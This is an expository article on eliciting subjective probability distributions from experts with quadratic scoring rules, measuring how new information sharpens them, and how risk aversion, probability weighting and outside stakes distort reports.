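# Eliciting Probability Distributions with Quadratic Scoring Rules and Measuring How New Information Sharpens Them

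## What the method measures and how its steps fit together

Expert elicitation turns a person's judgement about something uncertain into numbers that other people can use. With quadratic scoring, an analyst asks an expert how likely each of several outcomes is, and pays her by a formula under which an honest answer earns the most on average. The analyst then adds up the squares of her stated probabilities to measure how concentrated her answer is. If the analyst asks again after the expert learns something new, the change in the total shows whether she has become more confident. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, date research on elicitation back to the 1960s and describe the usual division of labour, in which the expert knows the subject and the analyst (or software) runs the process.

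### Why ask for a distribution

Suppose that three firms are bidding for a contract, and that outcomes A, B and C are wins for the first, second and third firm. C alone means the measure of concentration defined below, so the third outcome is always called "outcome C". An expert on the industry puts the chances at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Some weeks later she reads a briefing on the bids, and it may be favourable or unfavourable to A.

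If the analyst asks only for a best guess, the expert answers A. A colleague who gives A a probability of 0.95 would give the same answer, as would one who thinks the three firms are almost level. A supplier deciding whether to prepare for the third firm's design needs the 0.2 probability, which the best guess leaves out. A best guess is also nearly useless for tracking the effect of the briefing. If the briefing raises the expert's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.8, she has changed her mind a good deal, but her best guess is still A. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's 1993 verdict that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

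Economists came to the same request for a different reason. They usually infer what people expect from what they choose, but Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Manski therefore proposes asking people for their expectations directly, as probabilities.

The probabilities are subjective. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Three Paths to Subjective Probability*, defines subjective probability as a measure of how strongly an individual believes something. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and denied that probability is a feature of the external world. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, cautions that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes", since a person's probabilities should take full account of what she knows. Two experts with different knowledge can therefore assign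 A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 without either being mistaken, and the analyst has no true probability of A to compare their answers with.

The expert's belief, q = (q1, ..., qn), is the set of probabilities she actually holds. Her report, r = (r1, ..., rn), is the set she states. The report is honest when r = q, but the analyst sees only r.

### Why pay, and why the formula matters

An expert who gains nothing from the answer may not think hard about it. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods in experimental economics, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) note that bored or tired participants may click through the questions. In one experiment they cite, half of the participants said that without payment they would have reported different beliefs, often ones that were easier to state. Answers can also be biased. For example, someone who has just kept most of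 the money in a sharing game has a motive to say that she expected everyone else to do the same.

The evidence that payment fixes this is mixed. Schlag and colleagues cite one study in which answers under quadratic scoring came closer to the actual distribution of outcomes than unpaid answers did, and another that found the reverse. They think unpaid questions are good enough when respondents are fresh, the task is simple and nobody has a clear reason to distort their answers. They also suspect that the comparisons understate the effect of payment, because in most of them stating beliefs was the participants' only task and had their full attention. The case for paying is therefore strongest when the questions are long, dull or awkward.

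A badly chosen payment can be worse than no payment, because it can reward the expert for exaggerating. Suppose the analyst pays her €100 multiplied by the probability she gave to whichever outcome occurs. If she believes the probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two outcomes, she can expect 100 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = €38 by reporting them honestly. If she reports that A is certain, she can expect €50. The analyst cannot tell this exaggeration from real confidence, which is what the method is meant to measure.

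### The score and the measure

The expert needs a fixed list of categories to which she can assign probabilities. These are mutually exclusive outcomes, or intervals of a quantity, that together cover every possibility. The three possible wins qualify as categories only if no fourth firm can take the contract and the client cannot cancel it.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and the outcome that occurred into a score. The quadratic score is

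S = 2rk − Σri²,

where k is the category that occurred. Higher is better. The score runs from −1, for complete certainty about something that did not happen, to 1, for complete certainty about something that did. The squares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.38, so the expert scores 0.62 if A occurs, 0.22 if B occurs and 0.02 if outcome C occurs.

Her expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to the outcomes. If she reports honestly, it is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.38. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report has a higher expected score than any other report. The quadratic score is strictly proper, unlike the €100 scheme above.

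The measure of concentration is informativeness, the sum of squared probabilities:

C = Σpi².

C runs from 1/n, when all n categories are equally likely, to 1, when one of them is certain. With three categories the minimum is about 0.33, so the expert's 0.38 is near the bottom of the scale. She leans only slightly towards A. Her C equals her expected score, as it does for any honest report, so the more concentrated an expert's belief is, the more she expects to earn by stating it.

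C measures how concentrated a forecast is, not how accurate it is. An expert who gave the same three probabilities to the firms in the opposite order would also have a C of 0.38. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) similarly distinguish sharpness from calibration in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Sharpness is their word for the concentration of a forecast, and it depends only on the forecast. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occur, so it depends on both the forecasts and the events. An expert who gives a probability of 0.3 on a hundred occasions is well calibrated at 0.3 if the outcome occurs on about thirty of them.

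The scheme relies on experts trying to maximize their average payoff, but many people also care about how much the payoff varies. Risk aversion is preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, such as €50 over a coin toss for €100. A risk-averse expert paid by a quadratic score has a reason to report a flatter distribution than the one she believes.

### Two sign conventions

The literature uses quadratic scoring as both a loss and a reward, and the names do not reliably show which is meant. The quadratic score, S, is a reward. The Brier score is a loss equal to 1 − S, so lower is better. It is the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of an online forecasting text, warns that readers easily confuse the two scores.

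Some writers reverse the sign of the Brier score or rescale it, but keep the name. MacKay (2025) does both in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring built around football predictions, by reversing the sign and halving the result. One of MacKay's imaginary forecasters gives a win, draw and loss the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the versions easy to compare.

| Version | Formula when category k occurs | Worst to best | Report of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 when the first outcome occurs |
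|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score S | 2rk − Σri² | −1 to 1 | 0.62 |
| Brier score | 1 − 2rk + Σri² | 2 to 0 | 0.38 |
| Reward form in Gneiting and Raftery | 2rk − 1 − Σri² | −2 to 0 | −0.38 |
| Reward form in MacKay | half of 2rk − 1 − Σri² | −1 to 0 | −0.19 |

The Brier score of 0.38 matches the expert's C only because she gave A a probability of exactly 0.5. If B occurs, her Brier score is 0.78, but her C is still 0.38.

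The choice of version doesn't affect the expert's incentive to report honestly, as long as a better score earns the expert more money. If a strictly proper reward is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it, the honest report still has the highest expected reward. Schlag and colleagues therefore write the payment as a + bS. Setting a equal to b keeps the payment between 0 and 2a, so the expert never owes the analyst money.

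### Where the pieces came from

The quadratic score originated in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could find it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their scores than to predict the weather, and so drifted into "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier proposed letting them state probabilities and scoring the squared error. Some colleagues objected, which Brier attributed partly to their disillusionment at finding how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

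Statisticians interested in belief itself then developed the theory. McCarthy described the general form of proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Savage made the rules a foundation for subjective probability in 1971, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, recounts that Savage's paper came out a month after his death and grew from at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti. Both men saw that one can read a probability as the sure sum a person would exchange for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Most scoring rules dealt with single events or short lists of outcomes until Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, extended them to quantities such as a price or a temperature. Their method cuts the number line at some point, scores the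 expert's probability that the value falls below the cut, and averages that score over all possible cuts. The journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, appeared in 1976.

### The steps in order

1. Set the payment. The analyst chooses a and b in a + bS and explains the rule to the expert before asking her anything.
2. Look for reasons to misreport that the payment does not remove. The expert may be risk-averse, or she may own shares in the first firm. The analyst then changes the payment or allows for the distortion.
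3. Fix the categories and collect the first report.
4. Calculate C from that report.
5. Give the expert the new information, collect a second report on the same categories, and compare. The rise in C is the sharpening, and a fall counts as negative sharpening. The analyst also calculates the movement, Σ(later − earlier)², because an expert can change her mind while C stays where it was.
6. Wait for the outcome, pay the expert, and check over many such questions whether her confidence was justified.

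It matters that the expert knows the scoring rule before she answers, because a score serves both as an incentive before the outcome and as a grade afterwards. Matheson and Winkler already mentioned both uses, and Friedman's *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* (1983) studied one rule in both roles. An analyst who introduces the rule only after collecting the answers can use it to grade them, but not to make the expert careful. In the model of *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the person paying commits to the rule and announces it before the person answering decides whether to spend money on finding out more.

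The later mark can also spoil the earlier incentive if the expert expects it. MacKay describes a prediction tournament at the University of York that scored every match by a proper rule. When he was leading with a few games left, he protected his position by giving more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A forecaster in second or third place is tempted to do the opposite, claiming near-certainty and hoping for luck. The scoring rule was sound, but the players wanted first place, which is not proportional to the score. The same problem arises when an employer pays a bonus to every forecaster whose score passes a threshold.

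A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the expert on the three bids had declared A certain and A had won, she would have scored 1 instead of the 0.62 for her honest report, and nobody could have told from that one contract that she had exaggerated. Averages over many questions are more useful, especially when compared with the score of a simple forecasting rule. Brier scored ten forecasts of rain at 0.19 on the loss scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had put the probability of rain at 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42.

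## How the quadratic payment rewards an honest distribution

### The expected score of any report

The expert chooses her report before she knows the outcome, so she has to judge it by the score she expects. She believes that category k will occur with probability qk, and if it does, her report scores 2rk − Σri². Weighting each possible score by its probability gives

Σqk(2rk − Σri²) = 2Σqiri − Σri²,

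because the subtracted term is the same whichever category occurs and her probabilities add up to 1. Adding and subtracting Σqi² turns the right-hand side into

Σqi² − (Σqi² − 2Σqiri + Σri²) = Σqi² − Σ(qi − ri)².

The expert cannot change Σqi², which depends only on what she believes. Her report affects only the second term, a sum of squares that equals zero when r = q and is positive for every other report. The honest report therefore has a higher expected score than any other. The proof assumes that the expert wants the highest average payment, so it does not cover risk-averse experts.

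Under this formula, a misreport lowers the expected score by its squared distance from the belief. For an honest report, that distance is zero, so the expected score is Σqi², which is C.

Suppose the analyst pays 25 + 25S dollars, which is always between $0 and $50. The expert on the three bids still holds the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The table shows what she would receive for several reports and her expected payment for each.

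| Report | If A occurs | If B occurs | If outcome C occurs | Average by her belief | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | $40.50 | $30.50 | $25.50 | $34.50 | none |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | $44.00 | $24.00 | $24.00 | $34.00 | $0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | $48.50 | $13.50 | $13.50 | $31.00 | $3.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | $50.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $25.00 | $9.50 |
| one third each | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $1.17 |

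The report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) differs from her belief by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares of these differences add up to 0.14, and 25 × 0.14 gives the $3.50 in the last column. Exaggerating earns her $8 more than honesty if A wins, but $17 less if B wins and $12 less if the third firm wins.

The analyst has to wait for the outcome before paying. If the analyst paid 25 + 25C dollars as soon as the report came in, an honest expert would get $34.50, the same as her average above. But the exaggerated report, with a C of 0.66, would earn her $41.50 for certain.

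### Why a payment in proportion to the probability fails

The scheme that pays €100 times the probability given to the true outcome has no subtracted term. Its expected payment is 100Σqᵢrᵢ, an average of the expert's own probabilities weighted by the ones she reports. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so she maximizes her expected payment by reporting a probability of 1 for the category she thinks is most likely.

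Suppose she moves one percentage point of probability from B to A in her report. Her expected payment rises by 100 × 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.3) = €0.20. Each further point she moves adds the same amount, so she does best by reporting zero for B, even though she believes its probability is 0.3.

Under the quadratic score, the effect of the same move depends on what she has already reported, because the −Σri² term is a penalty that increases as the report becomes more concentrated. A small shift from B to A changes her expected score at the rate 2(qA − qB) − 2(rA − rB). The shift raises her expected score as long as her report understates the gap between her probabilities for the two firms, and lowers it once the report overstates that gap.

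### Logarithmic and spherical scoring

Two other strictly proper rules are common. The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the category that occurred. The spherical rule pays that probability divided by the square root of the sum of the squared reported probabilities.

| Rule | Score when category k occurs | Range | Expected score of an honest report | Expected loss from reporting r |
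|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2rk − Σri² | −1 to 1 | Σqi² | Σ(qi − ri)² |
| Logarithmic | ln rk | −∞ to 0 | Σqi ln qi | Σqi ln(qi/ri) |
| Spherical | rk / √Σri² | 0 to 1 | √Σqi² | √Σqi² − Σqiri / √Σri² |
| Linear (not proper) | rk | 0 to 1 | Σqi² | Σqi² − Σqiri, which can be negative |

If we treat the belief and the report as arrows, the expected score under the spherical rule is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. It is highest when both arrows point the same way. Since only one set of probabilities points in any given direction, the report must then match the belief.

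As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, every proper rule has its own measure of uncertainty, which is the expected score of an honest report, and its own measure of how far a report is from a belief. For the logarithmic rule, these are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. An analyst who pays by the logarithmic rule can still calculate C from the reports, but an honest expert no longer expects to score C. Under the spherical rule, she expects to score the square root of C, which ranks beliefs in the same order as C does.

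### Selten's case for the quadratic rule

The economist Reinhard Selten argued for the quadratic rule from first principles in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). He wanted a way to compare theories that predict the results of experiments with probabilities. He proved that only the quadratic score, up to the choice of a and a positive b, meets four requirements:

- Symmetry: renumbering the categories does not change the scores.
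- Elongational invariance: adding a category with a reported probability of zero does not change the scores for the other categories.
- Incentive compatibility: the honest report, and no other, has the highest expected score.
- Neutrality: reporting r when the belief is q costs as much as reporting q when the belief is r.

The logarithmic and spherical rules fail only neutrality. If the belief is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the report is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the quadratic loss is 0.14, and it stays 0.14 if the two distributions are swapped. The logarithmic loss is 0.23 before the swap and 0.20 after it. Selten thought this difference was unfair to competing theories, because if either of two theories might be true, a rule should penalize mistaking the first for the second as much as mistaking the second for the first.

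Selten also objected that the logarithmic rule is far too sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores differ by 4.6, the same difference as between two experts who gave the true outcome probabilities of 1 and 0.01. Their quadratic scores differ by only about 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1. An expert who gives zero probability to the outcome that occurs gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and Selten did not accept that this mistake should outweigh any number of good forecasts.

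That objection matters in practice because nobody can pay an infinite penalty. If the analyst sets a minimum payment, the expert gains by reporting zero for categories she thinks very unlikely, since she can move that probability elsewhere at no extra risk. But the quadratic score barely changes between reports of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, a difference that may matter a great deal to an insurer.

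Neutrality is harder to defend as a requirement for paying experts than for comparing theories. An expert has only one belief and will report it honestly under any strictly proper rule, whether or not the losses are symmetric. A similar dispute followed Friedman's proposal that a rule should also be "effective", meaning that reports further from the belief, by some measure of distance, always have a lower expected score. The quadratic and spherical rules have this property, and Friedman conjectured that the logarithmic rule does not. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, reports Nau's reply that the property is difficult to justify as a requirement.

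### The case for the logarithmic rule

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the category that occurred. With more than two categories, it is the only proper rule with this property, a result Bickel credits to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). The quadratic score also depends on how the expert divided the rest of her probability. Suppose a colleague reports 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and nothing for C. If A occurs, he scores 0.595, while the expert scores 0.62 even though she gave A only 0.5.

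Bickel measured how often this might happen, using five years of midterm exams from a Stanford decision analysis course. The 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions, and the course scored them with the logarithmic rule. When Bickel rescored their answers with the quadratic rule, the two rankings over the whole exam were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.991. On single questions, the correlation fell as low as 0.906. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped at least 21% in rank under quadratic scoring. On another, more than a quarter of the class would have been in a pair where the student who gave the right answer a higher probability scored no better than the other. Bickel expected students to find such results arbitrary.

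The logarithmic rule also fits the usual statistical treatment of evidence. An expert's logarithmic scores over a series of forecasts, each made with the earlier outcomes known, add up to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole series. The difference between two experts' totals therefore measures how strongly the outcomes favour one over the other, and an analyst can use it to update the weight given to each. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that choosing a statistical model by its logarithmic score is the same as maximum likelihood, the most widely used method for estimating probability distributions.

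Bickel's data concern scoring people after the event, where his case is strongest. An expert deciding what to report does not know which category will occur, and the quadratic rule gives her no reason to move probability between the categories that do not occur. For the method described here, the quadratic rule has the advantage that payments are bounded and the expected score equals C. The analyst can also pay experts by the quadratic rule and compare them by the logarithmic rule, provided that they are not also rewarded for how they compare.

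### Setting the constants

In the payment a + bS, the incentive comes entirely from b. A misreport costs the expert b times its squared distance from the expert's belief. Setting a at least as large as b ensures that the expert never owes money.

This protection is expensive because, with a = b = 25, an expert who reports one third for each firm gets $33.33 without knowing anything about the industry. Bickel prefers a scale that gives nothing for a uniform report and the maximum for certainty about the right answer. For three categories and a maximum of $50, the payment becomes −25 + 75S dollars. The exaggerated report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would then cost the expert $10.50 on average instead of $3.50, but an expert who was certain and wrong would owe $100, so this scale is easier to use for exam marks than for money.

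Raising b is the other way to strengthen the incentive, but the penalty for small misreports stays small unless b is large. If the expert moves probability d from one category to another, she loses 2bd² on average. With b at $25, moving 0.1 costs her 50 cents and moving 0.01 costs half a cent. To make a shift of 0.05 cost $1, the analyst would have to set b at $200 and pay up to $400.

Other smooth rules have the same problem, because the expected score peaks at the honest report and any smooth curve is almost flat near its peak. The logarithmic rule is steeper where the expert's probabilities are small, but it too penalizes the smallest errors very little. A payment of 25 + 25S therefore gives the expert a clear reason not to report 0.8 when she believes 0.5, but almost no reason to work out whether her probability is 0.50 or 0.53, since the difference is worth less than five cents.

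### What happens when there are many categories

The incentive becomes weaker still as the number of categories grows. *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space* (de Haan, 2020) proved that the expected penalty for any given misreport tends to zero as the analyst divides a range into a growing number of equal intervals. Each of n intervals holds a probability of roughly 1/n, so the squared difference between belief and report in each interval is of the order of 1/n², and the sum over all n intervals is of the order of 1/n.

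An expert can misreport her beliefs badly and still lose little on average when there are many categories. Suppose she thinks that n categories are equally likely, but reports that half of them are impossible and the rest are equally likely. She believes each category has probability 1/n, but reports 2/n for half of them and zero for the others, so her report differs from her belief by 1/n in every category. The squared distance is n × 1/n² = 1/n. With b at $25, she loses $2.50 on average if there are ten categories and $0.25 if there are a hundred.

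de Haan also simulated an expert whose belief about a quantity between 0 and 200 follows a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 15. By the squared-distance formula, reporting a centre of 70 instead would cost her about $6 under our payment if the intervals are 10 wide. With intervals 1 wide it would cost about 60 cents, and with intervals 0.1 wide about 6 cents. The simulated payoffs flattened in the same way, although the misreport was just as serious each time.

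For ordered quantities, the analyst can avoid this by using Matheson and Winkler's average over cuts of the number line. The loss then depends on the gap between the two cumulative distributions and does not vanish as the intervals get finer. However, the expected score of an honest report is no longer C.

De Haan proposes another remedy, the Random Partitions method, which pays either a fixed prize or nothing:

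1. The analyst announces how a random draw will divide the possible outcomes into groups, and each group into smaller subgroups.
2. The expert reports her distribution, and the analyst makes the draw.
3. The outcome falls into one of the groups. Within that group, the analyst finds the subgroup to which the report gave the highest probability.
4. The expert wins the prize if the outcome lies in that subgroup.

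She does not know which comparison the draw will make from her report, so she does best to report every part honestly. In de Haan's simulations, this incentive stayed strong as the intervals became finer. With only a few categories, however, the method cannot identify the exact probabilities. In a three-outcome example with beliefs of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, an honest report wins the prize 67.2% of the time, compared with 61% for a report of 0.56, 0.2 and 0.24. But any report that ranks the outcomes correctly and gives the most likely one less than half the total does as well as the honest report. The quadratic rule is therefore the better choice for a question like the one about the three bids, while de Haan's method is better for a fine grid.

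### Paying for the work of finding out

So far we have treated the expert's belief as fixed. The analyst often also wants her to improve it, for example by reading the briefing on the bids before she answers. The quadratic payment rewards this too, because she expects to be paid less if she reports an out-of-date belief.

Suppose she thinks the briefing is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to A. Favourable news would move her belief to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and unfavourable news would move it to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The average of the two is her present belief, as it must be if she is consistent. With favourable news, C would be 0.66 and she would expect $41.50. With unfavourable news, C would be 0.38, the same as now, and she would expect $34.50. She therefore expects $38.00 on average if she reads the briefing, compared with $34.50 if she doesn't. Reading it is worthwhile if the effort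 costs her less than $3.50.

Even the unfavourable news is worth having. It leaves her no more confident, but if she kept her old report after learning it, she would expect only $31.00. In general, the value of information under the quadratic payment is b times the average squared distance between her present belief and her belief after the news.

A different rule can reward the same research much better. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) wrote *Optimization of Scoring Rules* after standard rules failed to make students put effort into grading one another's work. They looked for the proper rule that most raises a forecaster's expected score for doing the research, when every payment must stay between fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, the best rule is V-shaped, meaning that a graph of an honest forecaster's expected payment against her belief has a corner at her starting probability.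 In effect, she bets on whether the true probability is above or below that point.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives an example in which a project has an even chance of success and research would move the forecaster's probability to either 0.75 or 0.25. Suppose the analyst can pay the forecaster at most $50. Under the V-shaped rule, the forecaster gets $50 if the outcome falls on the side she named and nothing otherwise. Research raises her chance of winning from one half to three quarters, which is worth $12.50 to her. Under the quadratic payment, the same research is worth $3.13. If research would move her probability only to 0.55 or 0.45, it would be worth $2.50 under the V-shaped rule and 13 cents under the quadratic payment.

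The V-shaped rule provides this stronger incentive but makes the report less detailed. A forecaster who believes 0.75 earns the same by reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so honesty is only one of her best replies. An analyst who needs the whole distribution to calculate C cannot rely on such answers. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty the unique best reply again, but the added penalty for misreporting is also small. With more than two categories, the best rule is a menu of bets, which raises the same difficulty.

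The V-shaped rule also requires the analyst to know the expert's starting probability, because the corner of the V must be placed there. If the analyst does not know it, the quadratic rule compares much better. Li and colleagues proved that for research of a given potential value, no single rule can guarantee more than 32 times the incentive that the quadratic rule guarantees in the worst case. This limit is loose, but it holds however little the research can achieve, whereas the quadratic rule's disadvantage against a correctly placed V has no limit.

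The answer changes again if the expert learns in many small steps. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, limited the average payment to an honest forecaster instead of every payment, so the logarithmic rule also qualifies. They looked for the rule that guarantees the largest reward for each further piece of information. When the analyst knows only that the steps are becoming small, the quadratic rule is the best of the smooth rules because it rewards a step of a given size equally, whatever the expert believed beforehand.

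However, Chen and Yu found that the logarithmic rule is best for an expert who is learning a coin's bias from repeated flips. Each flip moves her estimate less when it is near 0 or 1, and the logarithmic rule makes up for this by paying more for small changes there. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) also studies how to make forecasts more precise when the expert pays for each flip, and ranks scoring rules by an "incentivization index". The best rule in that setting depends on how the analyst measures the forecast's error.

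These results give an analyst a reason to replace the quadratic rule when the main aim is to get the research done and its likely effect on the expert's belief is known. An analyst who wants the full distribution and cannot predict what the expert might learn can keep the quadratic rule and raise b. Doubling b doubles the briefing's value to the expert, from $3.50 to $7.00, and doubles the cost of every misreport.

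## When risk attitudes and outside stakes distort reports

An honest report earns the most on average, but an expert may care about more than the average. She may dislike variable payments, or give unlikely outcomes too much weight when she chooses. She may also stand to gain from one of the outcomes. Any of these can change her report, and therefore C, without changing her belief.

### How risk aversion flattens a report

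Suppose the third firm drops out, and the expert believes that A will win with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Under the payment of 25 + 25S dollars, reporting r for A earns her 50(1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if A wins and 50(1 − r²) dollars if B wins. An honest report of r = 0.8 earns her $48 if A wins and $18 if B wins, so her expected payment is $42.

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which converts money into the value a person places on it. If the expert's utility is the square root of her payment, each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. She would rather have an extra dollar when B wins and she has only $18 than when A wins and she has $48. She chooses r to maximize

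0.8√(50(1 − (1 − r)²)) + 0.2√(50(1 − r²)),

and the best choice is about 0.737. This report earns $46.54 if A wins and $22.84 if B wins. It lowers her average payment by only 20 cents, but narrows the gap between the two payments from $30 to less than $24. She values the honest report as much as a sure $40.85, and the flatter one as much as a sure $41.13.

The analyst calculates C from the report as 0.737² + 0.263² = 0.61, whereas the belief has a C of 0.68. Since C cannot fall below 0.5 with two categories, the report understates the belief's concentration above that minimum by more than a third.

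Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules all have this effect. With two outcomes, a risk-averse expert reports a probability between her belief and one half, and the more risk-averse she is, the closer she goes to one half. She is honest only if she thinks the outcomes are equally likely or is certain of one of them. With more categories, her report under the quadratic rule satisfies

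ri = qi u′i / Σqj u′j,

where u′i is the value to her of an extra dollar if category i occurs. An extra dollar is worth most in the categories that pay least, which are the ones she thinks least likely, so she moves probability towards them.

Some probabilities move past an equal share. In Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's example with the logarithmic rule, an expert who believes one of three categories has a probability of 0.30 reports 0.347, which is more than a third. But the ranking of the categories stays the same and the ratios between their probabilities shrink, so C always falls.

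The error remains when the analyst compares two reports. With all three firms still bidding, the square-root expert would report her original belief of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as about (0.465, 0.311, 0.224). After a favourable briefing, she would report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as about (0.714, 0.143, 0.143). C would rise from 0.36 to 0.55 in her reports but from 0.38 to 0.66 in her beliefs, so the analyst would measure sharpening of 0.19 instead of the true 0.28.

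### Why the distortion is smaller for spread-out beliefs

These examples have only two or three categories. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012), in *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, studied the quadratic rule for quantities divided into intervals and concluded that ordinary levels of risk aversion hardly distort the reports, so an analyst can recover the main features of the belief without correcting them.

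The reason is that the payments differ less. The expert's payments for two categories differ by 2b times the difference between the probabilities she reported for them. Suppose she divides her belief about a price over ten intervals, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18 in the lower five and the same numbers in reverse order in the upper five. An honest report earns her between $22.61 and $30.61, so she has little variation to insure against. With square-root utility, she changes each probability by less than 0.01, and C falls only from 0.136 to 0.132.

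Using ten intervals does not prevent distortion if the expert thinks only two of them are possible. If she believes the probability is 0.8 for one interval, 0.2 for the next and zero for the rest, she faces the same choice as in the two-firm example and reports 0.737 instead of 0.8. The distortion can therefore grow as news makes her more confident, although it disappears if she becomes certain. The analyst may then underestimate how much the news sharpened her beliefs, because her first report may be nearly honest and her second much too flat.

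The result also assumes subjective expected utility, meaning the expert weights the utility of each payment by her own probability of receiving it. It does not cover an expert who distorts those probabilities.

### Why a larger payment may not help

Raising b makes every misreport more expensive, but it also makes the payment riskier. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the net effect depends on relative risk aversion, which is how much a person dislikes gambling a given percentage of her money. If relative risk aversion stays constant as the payment grows, as it does with square-root utility, scaling the whole payment does not change the report. If it rises with the payment, scaling the payment up makes the report flatter.

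A fixed fee can reduce this distortion. If the analyst adds $50 to every payment, the square-root expert reports 0.77 instead of 0.74, because the guaranteed money makes her less worried about a bad score.

Whether she needs this reassurance depends on whether she considers the payment together with her savings. If she had $10,000 in savings and applied the square root to her total wealth, her report would round to 0.80 even without a fee. But participants in laboratory experiments are often risk-averse even about small gambles, which suggests that they consider the payment separately from their savings.

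### Distorted probability weights

People also seem to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and moderate and large ones as smaller. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes this with a weighting function proposed by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman:

W(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the function leaves probabilities unchanged, and lower values distort them more. In the rank-dependent model of choice, the better of two payments gets the weight W(p), where p is its probability, and the worse payment gets 1 − W(p). With γ at 0.7, the expert in the two-firm example gives A a weight of 0.68 instead of 0.8. She reports 0.68 even if she is indifferent to variation in money, and C is then 0.56.

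Unlike square-root utility, this distortion can lead experts with different beliefs to give the same report. With γ at 0.7, an expert reports exactly one half for any belief between about 0.43 and 0.57, because neither outcome gets enough weight to be worth favouring. Experiments do find too many reports of one half. When Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) asked 93 people about events with known probabilities, 15.3% of the reports were exactly one half, although that was correct for only 5% of the questions.

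If the analyst knows an expert's utility function, he can cancel its effect by building the inverse function into the payment. If the expert's utility is the square root of the payment, for example, a payment proportional to (1 + S)² makes utility linear in the score S. Carvalho proved that an expert with distorted weights would still misreport under this payment. She would report her decision weights, which depend on each category's probability and on how its payment ranks. To recover her belief, the analyst would also have to measure her weighting function.

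### Outside stakes and hedging

Suppose the expert owns shares that will gain value if A wins. If she is risk-averse, she will want the analyst to pay her more when A loses, since she will then have less money from elsewhere. She can arrange this by reporting a lower probability for A than she believes, which hedges against a loss on her shares.

For a case with only two firms bidding, the table shows the best report for an expert who has square-root utility and is paid 25 + 25S dollars.

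| Her belief about A | C of her belief | Report and C with no stake | With $50 more if A wins | With $1,000 more if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.74 (C = 0.61) | 0.68 (C = 0.56) | 0.44 (C = 0.51) |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 (C = 0.50) | 0.41 (C = 0.51) | 0.18 (C = 0.71) |

An outside stake can therefore push C in either direction. With $1,000 at stake, a fairly confident expert looks undecided, and an undecided expert looks confident that A will lose. An expert who wanted only the highest average payment would still report honestly, because her report can't change what her shares earn.

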